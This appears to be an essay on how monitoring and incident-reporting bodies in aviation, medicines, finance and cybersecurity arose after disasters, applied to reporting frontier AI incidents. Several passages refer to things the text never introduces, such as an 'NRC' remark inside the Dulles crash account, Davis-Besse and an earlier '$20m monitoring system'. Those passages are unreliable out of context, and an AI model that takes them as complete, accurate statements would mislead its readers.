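In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, from the northwest. A controller told the pilots they were "cleared for the approach". They took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, but there were mountains ahead, and they narrowly avoided hitting the ground.

United had recently started a programme that encouraged crews to report safety problems anonymously. The pilots reported what had happened, and the company sent its other pilots a notice explaining the danger. The programme was internal to United, as NASA's ASRS later recounted in a safety bulletin. It worked as designed, but pilots at other airlines learned nothing from it.

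About six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA flight 514 received the same clearance for the same approach and interpreted it the same way. The plane hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport. All 92 people on board died, according to *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents.

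It concluded that the probable cause was the crew's decision to descend. It also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and employs the controllers, had failed to respond to long-standing concerns about how responsibility was divided between pilots and controllers after such a clearance. Pilots expected the controller to warn them about high ground, while controllers expected the pilots to check their charts for it.

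United had no channel for reporting its near miss to TWA, but the FAA had been receiving general complaints about the wording for several years. A reporting system might have turned a vague complaint into a specific example with a place and an altitude, which is harder to ignore. But the NRC had specific examples and still did not act in time.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crash led to calls for devices that warn pilots of high ground, changes to how controllers and pilots communicate, and confidential reporting systems. Better reporting therefore can't be the only cause of any later fall in crashes of this kind, and the warning devices alone probably prevented many.

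### Why NASA collects the reports

The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish people who used it. But pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power to discipline anyone, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976, and the FAA paid for most of it.

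A report goes through a few steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes an event on a form, with contact details on a strip at the top.
2. Analysts at NASA, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may telephone the person for more detail.
3. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
4. They send back the identity strip as proof that the person filed a report, and remove names from the rest.
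5. The anonymous report goes into a public database.

Alerts from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can be very specific. One bulletin lists recent alerts about ambiguous taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana and the failure of an autopilot component on a Boeing 747.

The immunity is narrower than people often suppose. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation from some other source, such as a controller's radar record, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

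- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the pilot had no other violation on record in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report to NASA within ten days

This safe harbour protects individuals who make honest mistakes but not airlines that neglect safety, so the FAA can still punish the conduct that most needs deterring. It also gives pilots a reason to report a mistake straight away, before they find out whether anybody else noticed.

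NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received roughly 400 reports a month in its early years and about 100,000 a year by the late 2010s. Because the reports are voluntary, the increase need not mean that pilots are making more mistakes. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, so the FAA has to make sure that hazards are fixed.

### Why a near miss can look like a success

The Davis-Besse incident could easily have been mistaken for good news, because the reactor was fine even though the valve stuck and the operators made a mistake. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people treat such events as warnings or as successes.

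In one experiment, students, NASA staff and space contractors judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. Pressed for time, the manager had skipped a review and not investigated a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions, followed by one of three endings. In one, the mission went well. In another, the flaw caused a problem, and the mission survived only because the spacecraft happened to be well placed relative to the sun. In the third, the spacecraft happened to be badly placed, and the mission failed.

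People rated the manager who avoided failure by luck about as highly as the one who succeeded, and much more highly than the one who failed. They did so even though the near miss had revealed a flaw that the lucky manager should have looked for. An organisation that judges people this way will tend to promote those who take risks and get away with them.

In another experiment, participants controlled an imaginary rover on Mars and chose whether to drive on or wait. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels, so driving carried about a 38% risk of losing the vehicle. One group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. The two groups' instructions were otherwise the same, according to the paper's electronic companion.

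Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2011 that three-quarters of the people who knew about the earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of those who didn't know.

Some of this could be good reasoning. If each storm really had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, a rover would survive three in a row only 22% of the time (0.6³), so three escapes are a reason to suspect that the danger is smaller than the engineers think. But participants were told the probability, and Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses made people feel safer about the same odds. The vehicle in the study was also imaginary, and a real operator might be more careful, or might be under much more pressure to carry on.

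In a later study of near-losses and insurance, Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck tended to let their insurance lapse.

How people interpret a near miss seems to have a large effect on whether they take precautions. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used examples such as hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw an escape as a disaster that did not happen became complacent, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer saw a disaster that almost happened when he asked what would have happened at full power, whereas the NRC's heading, "valve malfunction", encouraged readers to see one that did not happen.

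Airlines show a similar pattern. In a 2016 study of American airlines between 1990 and 2007, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley used a statistical model that in effect compared each airline with itself over time. Airlines had fewer accidents after an accident, whether their own or another company's. They also had fewer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

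If airlines struggled to learn from the less dramatic near misses after decades of collecting reports, a new reporting system for AI will probably struggle too. It might help to score each event by the harm it could have done with slightly worse luck, as well as by the harm it did. The May 2026 probing of Hugging Face would score low on actual harm but high on potential harm.

### Where AI differs

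In both industries, somebody noticed the danger in time, but the knowledge stayed inside one organisation or got stuck within a regulator. Both industries built a channel for sharing it only after a disaster, although United had built part of the solution beforehand with its own programme. The channels protected the people who used them, INPO by keeping its ratings private and ASRS by removing names from reports.

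Frontier AI has far fewer companies than nuclear power or aviation. INPO had 27 members when the NRC described it, and hundreds of thousands of people could send reports to NASA. If only five or six AI developers join a reporting scheme, removing the name from a report will not hide its source for long, because rivals can often guess it from the type of model or test. NASA's immunity would not transfer easily either, because it relies on pilots' fear of losing their licences. AI engineers don't have licences and are more likely to worry about their employer's reaction.

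AI companies also compete with each other in a way that nuclear power companies did not. For most of INPO's early years, an American power company had a regional monopoly and charged prices that a state regulator approved, so it lost nothing by showing a visiting engineer from another state how it ran its reactor. An AI developer would have to worry about what a competitor's staff learned from its logs, so a body modelled on INPO would probably need inspectors who do not work for any of the developers. Those inspectors would lack some of the expertise that made INPO's visits useful.

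AI developers share only part of the harm from each other's incidents, because an incident that slows one developer can help its rivals. In nuclear power, by contrast, the owner of a plant in Ohio gained no customers when a reactor in Pennsylvania melted down.

AI systems also change much faster. The valve at Three Mile Island was like the one at Davis-Besse, so the lesson was still valid 18 months later. A frontier model may be out of date in half that time, so a warning that waited nine months for a reply, as the Tennessee Valley Authority's did, might arrive after the model was no longer in use. But some weaknesses last longer than the models. In 2026, several developers had trouble with test environments from the same contractor, and if the first to discover the problem had promptly told the others, it could have helped them whichever models they were testing.

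Noticing near misses is the one thing that should be easier with AI. NASA depends on pilots choosing to fill in a form, while an AI developer can search its agents' logs automatically, so a lack of reports should be less of a constraint than it was in aviation. More reports may not be enough, though, since the NRC had no shortage of them in 1978.

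## When an incident leads to new monitoring, and how long it lasts

Three Mile Island and the 1974 crash near Dulles each led to a new reporting body within two years. Many accidents lead to no new body, and some new bodies close within a few years. The size of the harm explains only part of the difference.

### Problems, proposals and politics

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon described lawmaking as three processes that run mostly independently. Officials start to see some condition as a problem, often because of an accident. Specialists develop proposals and may promote them for years before anyone in power takes an interest. Elections, pressure groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A new law becomes likely when all three line up, a moment Kingdon called a policy window.

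The chance to pass a law after an incident soon ends, because news coverage shifts to other subjects, officials feel they have dealt with the matter, or a key supporter leaves office. Lawmakers seldom have time to design a law from scratch, so the proposals that pass tend to be ones somebody had already written.

The American law on oil spills fits this account. Congress had been deadlocked since 1975 over a national scheme to decide who pays for a spill. In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year by 375 votes to 5, as Kahn (2007) recounts in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*

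Thomas Birkland studied focusing events like this one in *After Disaster* (1997). By his definition, they are also fairly rare, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. The timing matters because an industry that hears of a failure first can prepare its own explanation.

Birkland compared how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Seismologists and engineers had organised before the big earthquakes, so they could come to hearings with proposals for research and stronger buildings. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both well organised before Three Mile Island, and each side tended to treat the accident as proof of what it had been saying.

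In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked whether governments learn from disasters or merely react to them. He found that lessons often build up over several disasters. Officials discussed tighter airport screening after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 and again after an airliner exploded off New York in 1996, but many of the ideas became law only after the attacks of September 2001.

An incident is therefore more likely to change policy if an organised group can explain it as a failure of the existing rules and has a workable remedy ready. It is less likely to if nobody speaks for the victims, or if two evenly matched camps are already fighting over the issue. This pattern is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because almost every law that passes turns out to have had an earlier draft and a champion. Votes in Congress allow a stricter test of the pattern.

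### How Congress voted after five disasters

Kahn examined how members of the House voted on 380 environmental measures between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen of the votes came soon after one of five disasters: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez spill, the gas leak at Bhopal, and the discovery of toxic waste under Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, had picked out the important votes and judged which side was pro-environment.

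Kahn compared each member's votes on the disaster-related measures with the same member's votes on other environmental measures in the same year. This removes the effect of differences between members and of general swings in opinion from year to year. If disasters prompt politicians to act, members should have been more willing to support the disaster-related measures than the others.

On average, they were 5.4 percentage points less willing. They were also 2.1 points more likely to miss the vote (the usual absence rate was 9.8%), perhaps because some opponents did not want their position on record while voters were watching.

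Kahn attributes the result to the bills themselves. Members who sponsored disaster-related measures took the pro-environment side in 72.7% of all their votes, compared with 56.9% for sponsors of other measures. In the years for which Kahn had the sponsors' names, controlling for the sponsor's voting record shrank the gap from 3.3 points to 0.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Environmentalists seem to have used the disasters to ask for more than usual, and they lost some votes as a result.

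The effects also varied widely around the average. Members were 15 points more likely to take the pro-environment side after Love Canal and 27 points less likely after Chernobyl. Those who took no money from corporations became more supportive after disasters, while those who relied on it heavily became less so. The House voted on raising nuclear companies' liability for accidents in 1975 and again in 1987, after two famous nuclear accidents. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 had stopped supporting the increase and only five had started supporting it.

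But Kahn's data may understate how readily Congress pays for monitoring, because the League mostly leaves out uncontroversial measures. In 1979, after Three Mile Island, the House voted 350 to 10 to spend another $5m on training nuclear inspectors, and the League did not count that as a key vote. That November, the House voted 217 to 161 to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report which reactors met its safety rules. On the same day, the House rejected a six-month halt to construction permits by 254 to 135.

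Three votes are not many, but they suggest that an accident makes monitoring easier to pass than restrictions. Monitoring is also often cheap. After Bhopal, Congress required factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. In 2004, the programme that collects the reports cost the Environmental Protection Agency $6.6m out of a budget of $8.37bn.

### Three disasters in medicines

In 1937, an American company sold an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and 107 people died. The law at the time required drugs to be pure and honestly labelled, but companies did not have to show that they were safe. A stricter bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It passed in 1938, and from then on companies had to demonstrate a drug's safety before selling it, according to Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues (2018), in *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*.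 (Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects.)

The 1938 law covered drug safety in general, so it applied to dangers that had nothing to do with poisonous solvents. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey, a drug reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the safety data were inadequate. More than 50 other countries had allowed it. The drug caused severe malformations in an estimated 12,000 infants whose mothers took it during pregnancy, and 40% of those infants died, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*.

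Cases of malformations linked to thalidomide had appeared in Germany by 1959, but no country had an organised way to collect doctors' suspicions about drugs on sale. The link became widely known only in 1961, when doctors in Australia and Germany made it public. The Australian, William McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* that up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had malformations, compared with the usual 1.5%.

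Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a form on which doctors report suspected side effects, in 1964. Four years later, ten countries began pooling such reports through the World Health Organization (WHO). *WHODrug* reports that the scheme had 165 member countries by 2019. Britain's new licensing law did not come into force until 1971, and it covered only new drugs. Officials began checking thousands of older ones in 1975 and finished in 1990, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*.

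Reporting schemes depend on a doctor suspecting the drug and filling in a form. British doctors and patients report perhaps 10% of serious reactions, according to an estimate in *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*. That can be enough to reveal effects as striking as thalidomide's. But heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to blame a painkiller.

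The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it. In June 2000, the FDA received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on an older painkiller, naproxen. At first, the difference was put down to naproxen protecting the heart. The label gained a warning in April 2002, and the manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes in patients on Vioxx than in those on a placebo. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives these dates.

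Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, tested whether British family doctors' records could have revealed the danger sooner. (Rofecoxib is the chemical name for Vioxx.) They used two methods:

- They compared 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. People currently taking the drug had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped.
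- They compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. This gave an increase of 83%.

The first method would have found the link within three years of the drug's launch, and the second within two, using only the records available at each date. But the researchers already knew which drug and which illness to examine, whereas a regulator would have to test many combinations and rule out false alarms. The second method can also exaggerate a drug's risk while its use is growing, because patients are more likely to be taking it in the later period anyway.

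The June 2000 trial produced a warning even earlier than the records would have. Vioxx stayed on sale for another four years partly because people explained the warning away, so better detection alone might not have led to its withdrawal much sooner.

Congress nonetheless responded with a 2007 law that told the FDA to build a system able to actively search health records, with a goal of covering 100 million patients by July 2012. In the resulting system, called Sentinel, insurers and hospital groups keep their own data. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *Major Moments in the Development of Sentinel*, the FDA's scientists design an analysis, and each organisation runs it on its own records and sends back only summary results. The FDA started work in 2008 and launched the full system in February 2016.

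Severe harm had not been enough to bring about active monitoring. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* points out that the diet-drug combination fen-phen was on the market with serious side effects for more than 24 years. It led to a $14bn legal settlement, but Congress ordered active monitoring only after Vioxx.

### Enron and Lehman Brothers

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and its shareholders lost tens of billions of dollars. Its auditor had approved the accounts. American audit firms largely supervised themselves at the time, with one firm reviewing another's work.

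Congress could not agree on a remedy until the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted an even larger accounting fraud in June 2002. The Senate then passed a bill 97 to 0, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law in July. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which began inspecting the largest audit firms in 2003.

The board examines recent audits, so it can find new kinds of careless auditing. But it doesn't monitor the risks that companies take. In 2008, several banks failed or needed rescuing within months of receiving clean audits.

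When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, banks and regulators struggled to add up how much money was at stake, because Lehman had thousands of subsidiaries and each database identified them differently. A standard identification code for each company would have helped, but each bank had reason to wait for another to pay for it.

Governments ended the deadlock, and the first legal entity identifiers, 20-character codes that each identify one company, appeared in 2012. A global foundation took charge of the system in 2014. Each company pays a small fee for its code, and anyone can search the records for free. Since 2018, European rules have in effect barred investment firms from trading for a company without a code.

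| Event and harm | Gap it exposed | New system | Years until it worked | Can it catch new kinds of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937: 107 deaths | Companies did not have to show that drugs were safe | Safety review before sale | Less than 1 | Yes, if the danger shows up before sale |
| Thalidomide, 1961: about 12,000 infants affected | Nobody collected doctors' suspicions | Yellow Card; WHO programme | 3 in Britain, 7 internationally | Yes, but it is poor at spotting extra cases of common illnesses |
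| Vioxx, 2004: an uncertain number of heart attacks and strokes | Doctors' reports missed a common illness | Sentinel | 11 | Yes, if the harm appears in health records and somebody looks for it |
| Enron, 2001: tens of billions of dollars | Audit firms supervised themselves | Audit oversight board | About 2 | Only in audits |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008: worldwide financial panic | Nobody could quickly trace who owed what to whom | Legal entity identifier | 4 to the first codes, 6 to the global foundation | It helps investigators but raises no alarms itself |

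All five systems watch for more than an exact repeat of the last disaster, but each has a blind spot, and the one in medicines was exposed only by another disaster. The delays mostly reflect how many organisations had to cooperate. Congress could order safety reviews by itself, whereas Sentinel needed agreements with many owners of health records. A shared record of AI failures would probably face delays like Sentinel's if developers kept their own logs.

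These cases say nothing about how often disasters lead to new monitoring, because all five are famous for having done so.

### How quickly people forget

Flood insurance purchases can show how long a disaster affects behaviour, because American households decide each year whether to buy a policy. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared insurance records with a national history of large regional floods. The number of insured households jumped in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to its old level within about nine years.

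The risk of a flood had not changed that much. Suppose a town has flooded three times in 60 years. A resident who knows the whole record puts the annual chance at 5%, and another flood the following year raises that estimate to four in 61, or 6.6%. A resident who remembers only the last ten years, none of which had a flood, raises their estimate from zero to 10% after the new flood, then returns to zero once that flood is more than ten years old.

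Gallagher found that the second kind of resident fits the data better. People may forget earlier floods, or may have moved to the town too recently to know of them. But as Gallagher observes in an article for the London School of Economics, not knowing about past floods is a poor excuse, since detailed maps already summarise the risk.

Seeing a flood on the news also had an effect. In places that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded community, insurance take-up rose a third as much as it did in the flooded community. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), a study of 153 counties in Georgia, likewise found that floods increased purchases only briefly.

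Congress's attention fades too. Kahn counted 52 mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980, but only three in 1987 and 1988. *The New York Times* stopped writing about each disaster within about three years.

An institution can outlast the attention that created it, because it has staff and a budget. But the law professor John Coffee argued in 2012 that financial regulation follows a "regulatory sine curve", tightening after a crash and loosening as markets recover. A crash briefly unites millions of investors who normally have no reason to organise. Once they lose interest, the financial industry keeps lobbying for smaller regulatory budgets, later deadlines and more exemptions, so regulators can lose much of their strength even if no law is repealed.

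### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, a few months after the discovery that Russian hackers had broken into federal agencies' networks through software from the company SolarWinds. The board brought together officials and private experts to investigate serious cyber incidents. Rosenzweig (2026) notes in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that its model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

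The board had much less power than the agency it was modeled on. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and only the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could assign it a case. It completed three reviews but never examined the SolarWinds attack, although Biden had ordered it to start there. In its last review, in April 2024, the board found that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let hackers linked to China read senior officials' email.

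In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone networks. The memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and ended membership of several advisory committees at once, according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that these included an aviation committee that had existed for decades, since the Lockerbie bombing.

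The board was investigating a major attack when it lost its members, so forgetting alone does not explain the loss. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, had warned that nothing held members to account for conflicts of interest. This was a reasonable concern, because private experts on the board could be investigating companies in their own industry. He asked for a review of the board's structure before anyone revived it. Four Democratic senators asked the administration in May 2025 to re-establish the board, according to Senator Warner's office (2025).

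The board still had no members in November 2026, when four large computer systems failed within six days. Microsoft's email service faltered for most of a day, and the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures at every American airport. A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and the National Security Agency's classified network went offline. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that officials tied none of the failures to hackers. The organisations have mostly investigated themselves, and no federal agency has published an account that examines the failures together.

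The old board might not have done so either. Its charter covered accidents that did enough damage, but all three of its completed reviews concerned attacks or security flaws.

On 17 November, five days after the first outage, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced a bill to create a board within CISA that would investigate both cyber and AI incidents. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connects the proposal to the outages. Much of the bill was probably written before them, as Kingdon would expect, because five days is very little time to draft one. In September, Senator Ed Markey had proposed an independent board with the power to compel evidence. Both bills were in committee in late November and will lapse if they do not pass by 3 January 2027.

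### What the survivors share

| Body | Regular money | Basis in law | Routine users | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit oversight board | Fees from listed companies and brokers | Act of Congress | Audit firms and their clients | Survived an attempt to abolish it in 2025 |
| WHO drug monitoring | Largely sales of a drug dictionary | National laws that require companies to report | Regulators and drug companies | 165 countries by 2019 |
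| Sentinel | FDA budget and industry fees | Act of Congress | FDA scientists | Running since 2016 |
| Legal entity identifier | Registration fees | Financial rules in many countries | Banks and regulators | Running since 2012 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Whatever CISA gave it | Executive order | None between reviews | Empty since January 2025 |

The bodies that survived have a legal basis, routine users, and fairly dependable funding. The Cyber Safety Review Board had none of these. MeriTalk notes that CISA managed, supported and funded it. Five bodies are too few to show which of the three factors matters most, but other cases help separate their effects.

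A monitoring body with a dedicated income can still be cut. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Office of Financial Research to look for risks across the financial system, and funded it with a levy on large banks. Although the office had a legal duty to do this work, the Treasury cut its staff sharply in 2018. Few people complained, because few relied on its work from day to day. The air crash investigators, by contrast, depend on Congress for their budget and have lasted since 1967.

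A legal duty seems to protect a body from sudden closure. The House voted in 2025 to abolish the audit oversight board and transfer its work to another regulator, but the proposal did not pass the Senate. By contrast, a memo was enough to close the cyber board. Much of the American government's response to the AI incidents of 2026 consists of task forces and voluntary practices, which a later administration could drop just as easily.

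Routine users help in a different way, because they notice when a service gets worse. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Effort to use health records to detect 'safety signals'* reports that one of Sentinel's leaders described its initial funding as cobbled together from various parts of the FDA. By 2019, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the agency had used Sentinel for more than 250 analyses and had committed, in an agreement on drug company fees, to expanding it. A system that people use every week can show its value in years without a disaster, unlike a board that meets only after disasters.

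### Are laws made in a crisis badly designed?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2005 that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act contained "quack corporate governance". She reviewed the research on several of its rules, including a ban on auditors selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Most of the studies gave little reason to expect that ban to improve audits. Congress had passed the rules within months, with little debate, and many were old ideas that their supporters had used the scandal to promote. Romano later proposed giving such laws an expiry date, so that Congress would have to review them in calmer times.

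American drug law is another example of a remedy that did not match the problem. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, and his bill had stalled until thalidomide revived it. The resulting 1962 law made companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. But thalidomide was effective as a sedative, and the existing safety review had already kept it off the American market. Requiring proof of effectiveness may still have been a good idea, but thalidomide was a weak argument for it.

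Coffee replied to Romano that investors can overcome the industry's lobbying only after a crisis, so the realistic alternative to a hasty law is usually no law. An expiry date would bring the law up for renewal when public attention was lowest and the industry was most influential. The 14-year deadlock over oil spills supports him, since debate in calm conditions had not led to a national scheme. Romano can answer that bad laws are also hard to repeal, so mistakes made in a crisis may last for decades.

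The amount of preparation before a crisis probably matters more than the crisis itself. Congress had argued about oil spills for 14 years before it acted, and about drug safety for five years before it passed the 1938 law. Rules that legislators write in a few weeks deserve more suspicion.

Romano's evidence also concerned rules about how companies run themselves, not the board that inspects auditors. An expiry date makes more sense for a restriction than for a monitor, because a bad restriction can do harm for as long as it lasts, while monitoring can produce the evidence needed to correct it. Congress could instead schedule a review of the monitor after five years and let it continue unless members voted to close it. That would provide much of the scrutiny Romano wants without letting the monitor lapse through inattention.

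## Monitoring built before a disaster, and the case for waiting

Some monitoring systems began without a disaster. Insurers were paying for ship inspections in the 1760s, and American biologists accepted oversight of gene-splicing in the 1970s before it had hurt anyone. These cases count against the claim that detection grows only after a costly incident, unless earlier losses had made people willing to accept monitoring. A more basic objection is that most detection systems are already about the right size, and that people who study disasters see only the cases in which waiting went badly.

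### Inspection as the price of insurance

In the mid-18th century, an underwriter asked to insure a ship had to examine it himself or trust what other people said about it. In 1760, underwriters, shipowners and merchants who met at a London coffee house formed a society to share this work. The society, now called Lloyd's Register, says that subscriptions to its Register Book, begun in 1764, paid for surveyors to rate each vessel. A ship got a letter for its hull and a number for its equipment, and the best rating was "A1".

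The subscribers benefited immediately because they could set a premium to match a ship's condition without visiting the dock. They also prevented free riding by keeping the book secret. The University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping* recounts that members of the underwriters' club faced fines for showing the book to anyone else.

But shipowners came to see the register as the underwriters' tool. In 1797, the society let London-built ships keep the top rating for 13 years, but identical ships from other British ports for only eight. Shipowners started a rival register in 1799. Both registers lost the public's confidence, and their combined subscribers fell from 358 in 1800 to 238 in 1833. They merged in 1834 under a committee of eight underwriters, eight shipowners and eight merchants, and that year's register had 721 subscribers. The new society paid most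 of its surveyors three or four times a skilled worker's wage, moved them between ports, and barred them from investing in ships they inspected.

A sound ship could still sink if its owner overloaded it, so in 1874 Lloyd's Register threatened to remove ships from its list if they sat too low in the water. Parliament followed its lead and made a similar rule law in 1890.

No single catastrophe led to the register. But shipwrecks were common, and underwriters had been paying for them for decades.

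American boilers have a similar history, but with a disaster. They exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s, according to HSB, an insurer that grew out of efforts to prevent the explosions. In 1857, young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed a club to discuss science and began debating whether insurance could give factory owners a reason to have their boilers inspected. They did not found the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB) until June 1866, a year after an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people.

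Factory owners who paid Hartford's premium got insurance and an expert inspection, and the company covered only boilers in good repair. In February 1869, its inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous, according to a company report printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with his hammer and knocked a hole in it. The company said it had found many such cases where the law already required yearly inspections, because official inspectors only tested whether a boiler held water under pressure. Hartford was advertising its own service, but unlike official inspectors, it had to pay when a boiler it had passed blew up.

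### Inspection as the price of money

Investors can make similar demands. In *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, Watts and Zimmerman (1983) tried to explain why companies bought audits that no law required. Investors who can't check a manager's figures will pay less for the company's shares. If fear of fraud takes 5% off the price of a $100m share issue, an audit that halves this discount raises another $2.5m, which may be far more than the auditor's fee.

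Watts and Zimmerman drew their evidence from the history of independent audits (Evans, 2003, *Auditing and Audit Firms in Germany before 1931*). According to the economist George Benston, outside accountants audited about 82% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, seven years before Congress required audits of companies selling new shares.

This is good evidence that companies will pay to be inspected when the law doesn't require it. It is weaker evidence that they will do so without earlier losses, since investors had already lived through many frauds and bankruptcies. The companies that went without an audit may also have been the ones with the most to hide.

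Oversight of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, is the clearest exception to the claim. In July 1974, a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off the riskiest experiments, partly because bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on precautions. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules that its grant holders had to follow. Universities set up committees to review experiments, and laboratories had to match their containment to the estimated danger.

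The technique had not harmed anyone. Universities and the NIH bore the cost, and scientists gained permission to resume their work and some protection against stricter laws. Congress considered several bills in 1977 but passed none. Even in this case, a related scare had come first. Around 1960, researchers had discovered a monkey virus called SV40 in polio vaccine that millions of people had already received, and Berg had planned to use the same virus in his own experiments.

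| Case | Who paid | What they gained at once | Earlier losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship classification, 1760 | Underwriters and other subscribers | Premiums that matched each ship's condition | Frequent wrecks |
| Boiler inspection, 1866 | Factory owners, through premiums | Insurance and an expert inspection | About 90 explosions a year, then the *Sultana* |
| Voluntary company audits, before 1933 | Companies | Cheaper capital | Frauds and bankruptcies |
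| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Universities and the NIH | Permission to resume research | None from the technique, but a contaminated vaccine |

In most of these cases, someone who stood to lose money could refuse insurance or capital until an inspection was done. The NIH had the same kind of power over its grant holders, although the public would have borne most of the harm from an escaped microbe. Governments sometimes act early without such pressure, as Illinois did when it passed its audit law before the July disclosures.

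Shipwrecks, explosions and bankruptcies were also frequent. Hartford insured 2,500 boilers in 1869, and an insurer with that many could learn within a few years whether inspection paid for itself. An insurer of frontier AI developers would learn this more slowly, because it would have only a handful of clients and might go years without a serious claim.

### Could insurers do the same for AI?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when buying insurance reduces harm overall. A company that can pass its losses to an insurer has less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance makes a company safer only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for this. An insurer can inspect its clients, charge careful ones less, refuse to cover unsafe ones, make clients pay part of each claim, or fund safety research.

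Trout's test has two steps. The first is to ask whether something is already making companies too careless, because otherwise insurers have nothing to correct. For example, a company might be unable to pay for the harm it could cause, be racing its rivals, expect a government bailout, or have overconfident founders. The second step is to ask whether insurers would correct that carelessness, which depends on the client, the risk, the type of insurer and how insurers compete.

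The $20m monitoring system from earlier, which halves a 5% annual chance of a $2bn loss, shows why both steps matter. A developer that owns only $600m would not buy the system, because it would reduce the developer's expected losses by only $15m a year. If the law required the developer to insure the full $2bn, a fair premium would be $100m a year without the system and $50m with it. The developer would then buy the system to save $50m on the premium. But it would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because even the lower premium is more than the $30m a year it expects to lose uninsured.

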